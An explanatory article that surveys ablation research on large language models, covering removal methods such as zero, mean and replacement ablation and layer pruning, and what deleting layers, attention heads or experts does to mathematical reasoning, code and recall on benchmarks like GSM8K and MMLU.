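# What AI systems lose when their reasoning components are removed

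## What it means to remove a part of an AI system

Ablation, in artificial intelligence, means removing or disabling one part of a system to see what the rest can still do. Most of the recent work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers delete whole blocks of a model's network or switch off small units, of which the network holds millions. They also remove things outside the network, such as the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer (its chain of thought) or a search engine connected to it. Disabling the parts that do the reasoning can show how a model's abilities are organised. If a model can no longer multiply but still summarises a news article, this suggests that the two abilities rely on partly different components, whereas a model that babbles whichever part is removed suggests that its abilities depend on the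 whole network.

The word "ablation" comes from surgery, and before that from the Latin for "carried away". In the nineteenth century the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and noted which functions failed, and later surgeons destroyed small regions of human brains to treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the term to computer programs in a 1975 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. Engineers had built every component of those systems, but nobody could tell from the design how much each one contributed to the result. They could find out by removing a component and running the system again, provided that it still ran. Disabling part of a model, unlike making a surgical lesion, is reversible, so a researcher can ask the model the same question with and without that part.

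### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens (words or fragments of words). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It then usually either samples from those probabilities or takes the most probable token, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes. The model adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the computation.

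Inside, each token first becomes a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The additions happen in layers, stacked one after another, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ as

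$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{att}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{ff}}$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives, and the two Δ terms are what the attention part and the feed-forward part add. After the last layer, L, the model rescales the stream (the LN below, for layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns those scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

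$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

The attention part consists of attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the sentence "The capital of France is", a head at the last position might copy information about "France". The feed-forward part reads only the stream at its own position. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number.

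Every step is an addition, so the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and the contributions of every head and feed-forward part. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that parts in different layers can therefore affect one another only through the stream. This structure makes ablation easy to carry out, because removing a part means removing one term from the sum. But every later part takes the altered stream as its input, so the later terms change too, which makes the result harder to interpret than it seems.

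Some models replace the feed-forward part of a layer with a collection of interchangeable blocks called experts, only a few of which run for each token. This is the mixture-of-experts design, and a small component called the router does the choosing. In the notation of *AIMER* (2026), a paper on removing experts, the router computes one score per expert, $z = W_r h$, and keeps the k highest. It gives each chosen expert i the weight

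$$g_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} \exp(z_j)}$$

and the layer's output is the weighted sum $\sum_i g_i E_i(h)$, where $E_i(h)$ is what expert i computes. Suppose there are four experts with scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, and k is 2. The first two run, with weights 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do nothing for this token.

All the heads in a layer have the same form and differ only in the numbers they contain, which were set by training without anybody assigning jobs to the heads. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment which parts do the reasoning. The brute-force way is to remove one head at a time. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that this takes L × H separate evaluations for a model with L layers and H heads in each. Its example is a 2019 experiment by Michel and colleagues on BERT, an early transformer with 144 heads.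 Most of the heads turned out to matter little to the model's accuracy.

### Ways of removing a part

Deleting a layer is the simplest case. The researcher drops both additions, so that

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$$

and the next layer receives exactly what the deleted one would have received. Engineers do this to make models cheaper to run, under the name layer pruning.

With a single head or neuron the researcher usually leaves the network's structure alone and overwrites the part's output. But with what? A transformer, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, has no null value for a component's output, so something has to go in its place. Write A(x) for the output of part A on input x. Three substitutes are in common use:

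- Zero ablation: $A(x) \rightarrow 0$.
- Mean ablation: $A(x) \rightarrow \mathbb{E}[A(X')]$, the part's average output over many inputs X′.
- Replacement ablation, which many papers call resampling: $A(x) \rightarrow A(x')$, the part's output on some other input x′.

Zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) puts it, since nothing in training makes zero the head's default output.

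For example, suppose that a layer writes 3.0 on average along some direction in the residual stream, but 5.0 on the input being studied. No other layer writes along that direction, and the next layer works properly only if the value along it is at least 2.0.

In the intact model, the next layer receives 5.0 and works. Zero ablation leaves it with 0.0, which is too little for it to work, so the model may fail the question. Mean ablation leaves it with 3.0, which is enough. Both methods erase the information that this input was 2.0 above the average, but zero ablation also removes the average itself, which the next layer relies on for every input. A researcher who used only zero ablation would conclude that the first layer was necessary for the question, while one who used only mean ablation might conclude that it was not. With replacement ablation, the result depends on which input is drawn.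 The next layer stops working if the first layer writes 1.0 on that input, but keeps working if it writes 4.0.

Real networks seem to behave roughly this way. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more aggressive method, because zeroing a part that is irrelevant to a task can put later, relevant parts in conditions that never occurred in training. In the paper's experiments, a stripped-down model had to keep more of its parts to perform well when zeros replaced the missing ones.

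Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm. One is deletion: the part carried information about this input, and that information is gone. The other, which they call spoofing, is that the substitute value itself misleads the later parts, either by resembling the trace of a different input or by contradicting what the rest of the network has computed. Only deletion tells a researcher what the part was for. Their remedy is to replace A(x) with the best possible constant,

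$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a),\, M(X))\right]$$

where M(X) is the intact model's prediction, $M_A(X,a)$ is the prediction with the part fixed at a, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. No substitute that ignores the input can do less harm on average. A randomly drawn value is a lottery over constants, and a lottery cannot beat its best ticket. The price is a search for a*, which Li and Janson run by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

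A more common way to limit spoofing is to choose the replacement input carefully. In a standard test, the small model GPT-2 completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The researcher replaces the part's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which keeps the grammar and removes only the identity of the people. This works well when such a matching sentence exists. It is much less clear what the matching input would be for an ability as broad as reasoning, and Li and Janson point out that a matching input may also leak useful information, because it depends on the original.

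Experts call for another technique, because the router already decides which of them run. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) forces the scores of unwanted experts down before the router makes its choice:

$$z_i \rightarrow -C \quad \text{for every masked expert } i, \text{ with } C \text{ very large}$$

Masking leaves the weights intact, so the experimenter can reverse it at any time. Before drawing any conclusion about quality, that study checked that the masked experts had never been selected. It also tried a soft version, which subtracts 2.0 or 5.0 from an expert's score, making the expert less likely to run without forbidding it.

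Masking an expert, unlike zeroing it, sends the token to another expert. In the example with scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, masking the first expert makes the second and third run, again with weights 0.73 and 0.27. Because a substitute runs, the layer still produces a full-sized output. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) sets the unwanted score to the lowest one present, $\min(z)$, on the ground that an extreme negative number can flatten the weights of the remaining experts. That should not happen under the weight formula above, since a masked expert drops out of the sum entirely, but the concern applies to models whose routers compute weights differently.

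The last technique removes no component at all. Researchers often find that a concept or a tendency corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, a unit vector $\hat{v}$, to which many heads and neurons may contribute. They can project that direction out:

$$h \rightarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

The term $h \cdot \hat{v}$ measures how much of the stream lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts that amount. A stream of (3, 4) with the direction (1, 0) becomes (0, 4), regardless of which part wrote the 3. In the earlier example, a layer wrote 5.0 along the direction. If a layer before it had also written 2.5, zeroing only the later layer would leave 2.5, which is still enough for the next layer, while projection would leave nothing along that direction.

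*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projected it out at every layer, because later layers could write the component back in if it were removed at only one. The target was a kind of response that the paper calls a derail. Derails fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 in one half of the experiment, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Each half derived its direction from different items, but the two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). The direction therefore accounts for most of the behaviour, but not all of it.

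### Measuring what is lost

Once a part is gone, the researcher has to grade the model, and there are two quite different ways to do it.

Likelihood scoring supplies the possible answers and checks which one the model gives the highest probability, without having the model write anything. Open generation has the model write its own answer and grades the result. A damaged model can do well on the first and badly on the second. For example, a model might give the right option a probability of 0.3%, each of three wrong options 0.1%, and gibberish the remaining 99.4%. Likelihood scoring would mark it correct, but in open generation the model would almost certainly produce gibberish. Longer answers make failure more likely, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next. If a solution takes 200 tokens, each token has a 99% chance of being right, and a single error makes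 the solution wrong, the model gets it right about 13% of the time.

Four tests recur throughout this literature:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional examinations.
- GSM8K: word problems in grade-school mathematics that take several steps to solve.
- HumanEval+: short programming tasks, which a computer grades by running the model's code against an enlarged set of checks.
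- HellaSwag: a short everyday scene, for which the model has to pick the most plausible continuation out of four.

Researchers usually grade MMLU and HellaSwag by likelihood, and GSM8K and HumanEval+ by open generation. Guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options, such as MMLU, and almost nothing on GSM8K, so a score of 25% on MMLU means that the test can no longer detect the ability.

A drop in a score needs a control, since any damage might have caused it. Physiologists who lesion animal brains use a sham lesion, in which they insert the instrument in the same place but pass no current through it. The usual counterpart for a model is a random control, the removal of an equal number of randomly chosen parts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of zeroing the five attention heads that seemed most important for GSM8K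 in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. The GSM8K score fell by 40.6% and a separate arithmetic score by 60.2%. Mean ablation of the same heads gave drops of 36.3% and 55.4%, so the choice of substitute hardly mattered here. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and barely changed the arithmetic score. The damage therefore depended on which heads were removed and hardly at all on how many. When a direction is projected out, the control is a random direction, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* included one.

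The random control deals with the size of the damage. To describe whether the damage was specific to one ability, researchers borrow the term "dissociation" from neuropsychology. A dissociation is a removal that harms one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, a second removal does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* repeats the textbook example, in which patients with lesions in Broca's area of the brain have trouble producing speech and patients with lesions in Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. Neuropsychologists infer from such a pair that the two areas work somewhat independently.

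A double dissociation requires a second result because a single dissociation may only show that one task is more fragile than the other. Suppose removing part P lowers a model's score from 80% to 30% on mathematics and from 80% to 78% on reading comprehension. P may do mathematics, or mathematics may be the first ability to fail under any damage. If removing part Q then lowers reading comprehension to 35% but leaves mathematics at 77%, a difference in fragility can no longer explain both results.

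Neuropsychologists have tightened the definition further. *Travel Planning Ability in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* reports one patient who planned journeys normally but did poorly on another kind of planning task, and a second who showed the opposite pattern. Because a good score and a bad score were not enough on their own, the study followed a criterion of Crawford and colleagues and also compared the gap between each patient's two scores with the gaps that occur among healthy people.

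The same check works for models, with random removals in place of healthy people. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* removed its five chosen heads, the GSM8K score fell by 40.6% and the paper's general score by 1.0%, a gap of almost 40 points. Random removal produced a gap of about 6 points between GSM8K and MMLU. The comparison is rough because the two gaps use different general measures, but the difference between them is too large for that to explain. This is fairly convincing evidence of a single dissociation. A double dissociation would require a second set of heads whose removal sharply lowers the score on another benchmark, such as HellaSwag, without affecting GSM8K.

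## Removing whole layers

Layers are the largest parts of a transformer that researchers routinely remove, usually to make the model cheaper to run. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from two small models, which then generated text about 1.3 times as fast. Whether a pruned model is still worth running depends on what the removed layers did.

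In 2024, models seemed to lose little when whole layers were removed. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from seven open models and tested them on MMLU. Llama-2-70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, stayed close to its full score until roughly half of its layers were gone, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. Other models followed the same pattern but dropped sooner, Mistral-7B after losing about 35% of its layers, Phi-2 after 25% and the Qwen models after 20%.

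They chose each block by measuring how little it changed the residual stream. If a block of n layers receives the stream $h_\ell$ and passes on $h_{\ell+n}$, its angular distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell+n}\|}\right)$$

The angular distance across a block of layers is 0 when the block leaves the stream's direction unchanged, 0.5 when it turns the stream by a right angle, and 1 when it reverses it. A block that turned (3, 4) into (3, 5) would score 0.03, and one that turned it into (4, −3) would score 0.5. Gromov and colleagues averaged the distance over 10,000 samples of web text, found the block of the desired length with the smallest average, deleted it and joined the layers on either side. They usually then trained the model briefly to recover performance, although the MMLU curves looked much the same without this training.

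The blocks with the smallest distances were mostly deep in the network, where layers resemble their neighbours more than early layers do. The last layer is an exception, and it changes the stream so much that Gromov and colleagues advise never dropping it. Deleting a layer near the start also disturbs far more of the network than deleting one near the end, because more layers come after it. The distance measure can mislead, however, because a layer that does almost nothing to ordinary web text may still do a lot when the text contains a sum.

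The pruned Llama-2-70B lost accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations. Deep layers might carry out the more complicated computations that reasoning requires, or they might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before its answer, because small errors accumulate. To distinguish between these, they had the model write out a chain of thought before answering MMLU questions, which made the answers long even though the questions mostly require knowledge. The score held up about as well as on ordinary MMLU, so they favoured the explanation about reasoning.

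The test has two weaknesses. The intact model scored only about 43% on MMLU with a chain of thought, against 69% without one, and guessing earns 25%, so the score had much less room to fall. A bad intermediate step is also less likely to spoil a multiple-choice answer than a GSM8K answer, where the final number has to be exactly right. HellaSwag is probably better evidence for the paper's claim, because the model writes nothing there and the score still fell immediately.

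After recovery training, the model's error in predicting the next token of plain text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump at the point where its MMLU score collapsed. Removing layers therefore damaged the model even while its MMLU score stayed flat.

### How scoring changes the answer

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) made it clearer how much the optimistic picture depended on the grading method. Song, Wang and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and graded each damaged model on the same MMLU questions in three ways. Under two forms of likelihood scoring, only the removal of the first few layers did serious harm, but under open generation, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial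 drops.

A model with layers removed can still rank the correct answer first among given options even when it can no longer generate that answer. A low score on open generation is therefore weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it seems, and a high score for ranking options by likelihood is weak evidence that the model still works. Open generation is the more relevant test for anyone who wants to talk to the model.

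In Song and colleagues' main retrieval test, the model has to find the value that belongs to a given key. Deleting one of the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while deleting any later layer had almost no effect. They conclude that retrieval sits mainly in the early layers. But they scored this test by likelihood, the same method that made the middle and deep layers look dispensable on MMLU. The result shows that the early layers are necessary for retrieval but leaves open whether the later ones are too. It would be worth repeating the test with open generation.

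The pattern was less clear in the older and weaker Llama-1-7B, even under likelihood scoring. Removing either of its first two layers lowered its score by up to 0.6, and removing some middle layers, notably 8 and 10, also lowered it. A further experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on elementary science questions, with and without a relevant piece of evidence in the prompt. With the evidence, almost every deletion reduced accuracy by less, and the difference was largest for middle and deep layers. Plausibly, those layers normally help to recall the fact and are needed less when the prompt supplies it.

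Results on HellaSwag are harder to reconcile. Song and colleagues found that deleting an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by up to 0.3, while deleting a middle or late layer made a negligible difference and occasionally raised it. Gromov and colleagues had found that any pruning lowered HellaSwag scores, even though they mostly removed deep layers. Both groups used multiple-choice scoring, so the grading cannot explain the difference. The models differ in size and generation, and Gromov and colleagues removed progressively larger blocks of layers while Song and colleagues removed single layers, but neither fact obviously explains the difference. The groups also classify HellaSwag differently, Gromov and colleagues as a test of reasoning and Song and colleagues as a test of knowledge.

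Even under the lenient grading, losses on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, extended from the early layers into the middle of the network, unlike those on HellaSwag. The MathQA losses were small, at most 0.08.

### The layers that mathematics depends on

The effect on mathematics is much larger with open generation. Song and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3-8B and had it write out solutions to GSM8K math problems. Deleting layer 6, 23 or 35 caused some of the worst losses, and accuracy fell by more than 0.5 in the most affected regions. Including four worked examples in the prompt instead of one raised the intact model's score, but removing the same layers still caused the model to fail.

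Song and colleagues describe layer 35 as the model's final layer, whose output goes directly into the choice of the next token. The loss from deleting it may therefore come from disrupting the writing of an answer that earlier layers had already worked out. This explanation fits the losses at layers 6 and 23 less well.

A few months earlier, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had searched more systematically in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They set every weight in one layer to zero, which has the same effect as deleting it, and repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. In the Qwen models, accuracy fell most when layer 23 was removed, and less when the layers around it were. In the Llama models, it fell most at layers 15 and 18. Without one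 of these critical layers, the models lost 60 to 80% of their original accuracy, and some removals left the model close to guessing.

The comparison was TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The largest losses there were only 10 to 30%, and no single layer stood out. TriviaQA also uses open generation (a response counts as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere), so the scoring artefact that Song and colleagues later found on MMLU does not explain the contrast. Answer length could still explain part of it, since a trivia answer takes a few words and a solution takes a few sentences.

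Every deletion removed one layer, and most did far less harm to mathematics than the deletions of critical layers, so the number of layers removed cannot explain the losses. This is a single dissociation between mathematics and recall, because Nepal and colleagues found no layer that was critical to TriviaQA.

The first layers are necessary for every task, not just mathematics. The Qwen models could not produce coherent text without layer 1, and neither could the Llama models when either of their first two layers was removed. The TriviaQA figures presumably exclude these layers.

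Removing a critical layer has a quite different effect. In one sample question, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model must work out how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. The intact Qwen model calculated a rate of 0.4 pages per minute, then 300 minutes, then 5 hours. Without layer 23, it set out the same correct steps in good English and got the same rate, but made errors in both remaining calculations. It divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400 minutes instead of 300, then converted 2,400 minutes into 30 hours instead of 40.

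Nepal and colleagues also removed the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer separately. At layer 23 of Qwen and layer 15 of Llama, each part contributed to the loss. At layer 18 of Llama, removing the feed-forward part did nearly all the damage, and removing the attention part did very little. So the important parts differ even among layers that matter for the same problems.

Nepal and colleagues offer a guess, which they label as exploratory, about why these layers are critical. They grouped the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their vectors, once after the first layer and again after each later one, and measured how far the groupings agreed. On mathematical text, the agreement fell sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, which is where the critical layers are. After the first layer, numbers tend to group with numbers and operators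 with operators. The critical layers may be the ones that relate the two kinds to each other. On trivia questions, the groupings hardly changed. However, the researchers used only one prompt per subject, and they note that the trivia prompt contained fewer kinds of token, which could by itself explain the lack of change.

Their best-supported finding concerns training. A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text (pre-training) and then refines it in various ways (post-training). Nepal and colleagues compared four versions of each model:

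- the base model, straight from pre-training;
- a version that had learned to follow instructions;
- a distilled version, which had learned from the output of a stronger model;
- a version from reinforcement learning, in which correct answers earned a reward.

The critical layers were the same in all four and across the five difficulty levels of MATH500. Post-training raised the scores but did not change which layers mattered for them. Whatever makes layer 23 of Qwen critical must therefore already be present at the end of pre-training.

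Song and colleagues ran a complementary experiment, replacing part of a layer instead of deleting the whole layer. In a distilled Llama, they restored the original model's output projection, a matrix through which a layer writes to the stream, one layer at a time. GSM8K accuracy fell by at most 0.06, mostly for early and middle layers. Swapping several early layers together lowered it by up to 0.4. Distillation seems to have changed many layers slightly, which is compatible with the overall pattern of layer importance staying the same.

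### Arithmetic and brackets

When a model scores lower on GSM8K, it may have failed to understand the problem, to plan, to calculate, or to keep writing sensibly to the end, and the score alone doesn't show which. Shrestha and colleagues tried to separate some of these failures by removing single layers from the instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They then tested the models on GSM8K, the programming tasks in HumanEval+, and XSUM, where models write short summaries of news articles.

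In both mathematics and code, some layers could be removed with minimal effect, including several early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, while removing others caused sharp drops in performance. Summarisation remained largely stable except when a removal made the model's text degenerate altogether. The tasks themselves may explain part of this contrast, since a single mistake usually makes a program fail but leaves a summary mostly good.

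Earlier work had blamed the failures mainly on repetition and looping, but Shrestha and colleagues found that text quality was largely intact around the sharp drops in Qwen and Llama. So they tested arithmetic in isolation, using 200 problems of the form "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", with single-digit numbers and answers. They examined only the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer, without having it write out a solution. They recorded whether the correct digit was the most probable one and how much that digit's log-probability had changed from the intact model's.

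A model that could still calculate but could no longer write a long solution would do badly on GSM8K but well on this test. Instead, removing a layer near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both measures, and those were also the layers whose removal hurt GSM8K scores. The intact Llama-3.1-8B base model gets only 58% of these problems right, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits, so the task is not trivial for it even with every layer in place.

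The test forces the whole calculation into a single pass through the layers, whereas a written solution can do one operation at a time. This makes the test especially sensitive to lost depth, so it might overstate how badly the model would calculate when writing out its steps. But the written solutions contain the same kind of failure. In one example from Shrestha and colleagues, a pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day each, then gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. The model had already set up the problem and got a single multiplication wrong, so writing the surrounding steps more carefully would not have corrected the answer.

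When they removed a quarter of the layers at once, average accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell to 29% across three model families.

Keeping track of brackets is an elementary programming skill. Every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same kind, sometimes many tokens later. Running a faulty program produces an error message that identifies the fault, and Shrestha and colleagues used these messages to sort the failures of Qwen and Mistral into unbalanced parentheses, undefined variables and other invalid syntax. Removing layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased bracket errors. In one sample, a pruned model wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, which opens with a square bracket and closes with a round one. The surrounding code was a sensible attempt at the task, comparing each element of a list with its counterpart at the other end, but the program could not run.

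Nepal and colleagues had also identified layer 23 of this model as critical for mathematics. It is hard to call it a mathematics layer, though, because matching a bracket has little in common with dividing 120 by 0.4 as subject matter. Both tasks have one exact answer that depends on particular earlier tokens, so the layer may contribute to precise operations of that sort, but nobody has tested this directly.

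Some of the losses on code were more superficial. Certain deletions led Mistral to garble the markers that separate a program from the text around it, which can make the grading software reject the answer regardless of the code's quality. A lower test score caused this way is weak evidence that the model has become worse at programming.

### What happens to longer reasoning

GSM8K solutions are short, but recent reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and on hard problems they usually do better when allowed to write more. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied how removing layers affects this gain. They used Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a reasoning model made by further training Qwen2.5-7B. They removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B, then raised the limit on its written reasoning in steps from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

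The intact models became more accurate as the limit on the length of their chain of thought increased. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B largely kept this gain, and on a set of graduate-level science questions it came close to the intact model or slightly beat it. With two or three layers removed, it scored much lower and hardly improved however much it wrote. The older s1.1-7B was more fragile. Removing one layer substantially reduced its gain from a longer chain of thought, and with two removed, writing more either made no difference or lowered its accuracy.

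A second way to use more computation is to let the model try the same problem many times. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B up to 32 attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was correct. Extra attempts helped the pruned model somewhat, but once two or more layers were missing, it still solved far fewer problems than the intact model. This suggests that removing the layers did more than make the model unreliable, since a model that was only unreliable should often have found the answer in one of 32 attempts.

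The written solutions hint at the reason. Wang and colleagues filtered out unproductive loops, then had another model count how often s1.1-7B checked its work, reversed an earlier step or set a subgoal. On AIME24, 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the intact model averaged 2.2 checks, 2.1 reversals and 5.0 subgoals. With one layer removed by ShortGPT, a method that picks layers on much the same principle as the angular distance, the averages were 0.9, 0.7 and 2.4. Longer reasoning helps partly because it gives a model the chance to catch its own mistakes, and the model with a layer removed caught fewer of them.

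As Wang and colleagues removed more of Qwen3-8B's layers with ShortGPT, its MMLU score declined gradually, but its AIME24 score was near zero by the time a tenth of the layers were gone. They also say that the AIME24 score collapses after the loss of a single layer, which seems too strong as a general statement. In their other experiments, Qwen3-8B without one layer still solved between 43% and 48% of the problems at the highest limit, averaged over three ways of choosing the layer. The collapse may be specific to the layer ShortGPT removes first.

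### Which layers matter

The studies agree that layers matter for reasoning but disagree about which ones. Wang and colleagues removed each layer in turn, tested the models on AIME24, and concluded that almost all layers make a real contribution and that reasoning does not depend on a small critical subset. Nepal and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, place the important stage in the middle of the network. They skipped an early layer s and measured how much this altered the contribution of each later layer l:

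$$D(s,l) = \frac{\|\Delta_l - \bar{\Delta}_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|}$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is what layer l adds to the stream in the intact model, and $\bar{\Delta}_l$ is what it adds after the skip. A value of 0 means the skip did not change what layer l adds. Skipping middle layers produced the largest disturbances, even when the researchers skipped a layer only while the model read the question and restored it while the model wrote the answer. Later steps must therefore use what the middle layers stored during reading.

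The table sets the results side by side.

| Study | Model | Measure | Layers that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | Deep blocks (chosen by angular distance) |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 6, 23 and 35 |
| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | Early and middle |
| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, MATH500 | 23 |
| Nepal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500 | 15 and 18 |
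| Shrestha and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | First-token arithmetic | Middle |
| Wang and colleagues | s1.1-7B | AIME24 | Nearly all |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-8B | Disturbance of later layers | Middle |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so layers 15 and 18 lie about halfway through, and three groups working on that model all point to its middle region. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so its layer 23 is more than four-fifths of the way through. Layer 23 is also on the list for Qwen3-8B, but that model has 36 layers, so the shared number is probably a coincidence. Shrestha and colleagues found the sharp drops at other layers in Mistral, and the layers also varied between mathematics and code.

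The summary by Song and colleagues doesn't reflect this variation. They write that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers. That fits their Qwen results, but in their closer look at Llama, removing early and middle layers caused the worst losses.

The length of the solutions seems to explain the conflict between Wang and colleagues and Nepal and colleagues better than a difference between models, since s1.1-7B is a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose that deleting a minor layer adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token, and deleting a critical layer adds 2%. On a solution of 200 tokens, the model without the minor layer succeeds 82% of the time, and the model without the critical layer only 2% of the time. A researcher would conclude that one layer matters and the other hardly does. On a solution of 5,000 tokens, the model without the minor layer also succeeds less than 1% of the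 time, so both layers look critical. Real models can correct some of their errors, so the true figures would be less extreme. On this account, both groups are right, because layers differ greatly in importance but the difference stops showing in the results when solutions are long enough.

Unlike the other results, the layer result from Zhang and colleagues measures how much a deletion changes what later layers add, not how much it changes accuracy. The size of that change does not show whether the answer is still correct, since many changes could leave the answer unaffected and even a small one could ruin it. Their finding that later layers depend heavily on the middle ones is a reason to expect that deleting middle layers harms reasoning, but it does not measure that harm.

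The evidence from Gromov and colleagues that deep layers matter for reasoning has a different gap. Their GSM8K test covered only blocks chosen by angular distance, most of them deep. It showed that removing these blocks harms reasoning, but they did not compare this with removing blocks of the same size from the middle, which might well have done more harm.

Like zero ablation, deleting a layer removes its average output, so a layer could look critical to mathematics only because later layers rely on that average. Mean ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its average, would help rule this out.

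The effects of single deletions also don't add up in any simple way. Shrestha and colleagues removed layers one at a time, retesting all the remaining layers after each deletion to find the one whose loss hurt performance least. After recovery training, this worked better than the standard methods for Qwen but brought no consistent benefit for Llama or Mistral. When they instead removed the eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B that changed the direction of the residual stream least, the model's GSM8K score fell from 79.3% to 0.9% before any recovery training. Llama-2-70B had kept its MMLU score after losing about half its layers by essentially the same rule.

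## Removing selected attention heads, neurons and experts

A layer that is critical for mathematics contains dozens of attention heads and thousands of neurons, but perhaps only a few of them matter. A researcher could remove those few to take away a model's ability to reason and leave its other abilities intact, unless the same components also handle grammar or social judgement.

### Single attention heads

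Song and colleagues studied layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, one of the layers whose deletion sharply lowered the model's GSM8K score. They removed the layer's 32 attention heads one at a time and had the model write out its solutions. Removing certain heads lowered accuracy by about 0.6, roughly as much as deleting the whole layer. Removing most of the others made little or no difference.

In Qwen3-8B, the heads whose removal hurt performance came in groups. Several heads in this model share the vectors through which they read earlier tokens, a design called grouped-query attention, and removing heads that share these vectors caused similar losses. The heads in a group are probably not duplicates, or the others would have made up for the missing one.

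Song and colleagues call these parts reasoning heads, which goes further than the evidence. They tested the heads of layer 35 only on GSM8K, so the model may need the same heads for any long answer. Layer 35 is also the last layer, which is an odd place for reasoning. Removing heads that copy numbers from the problem into the solution, or keep the answer in the right format, could cause the same loss. Testing whether the model can still summarize a news article without these heads would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody seems to have tried it.

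The pattern did not carry over to a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a single head lowered the GSM8K score by at most about 0.03 at layer 12, 0.015 at layer 18 and 0.008 at layer 30, and some removals at layer 18 slightly raised it. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a loss of 0.008 is ten or eleven problems. Losses this small hardly support Song and colleagues' conclusion that the distilled model still relies heavily on a small number of specialised heads.

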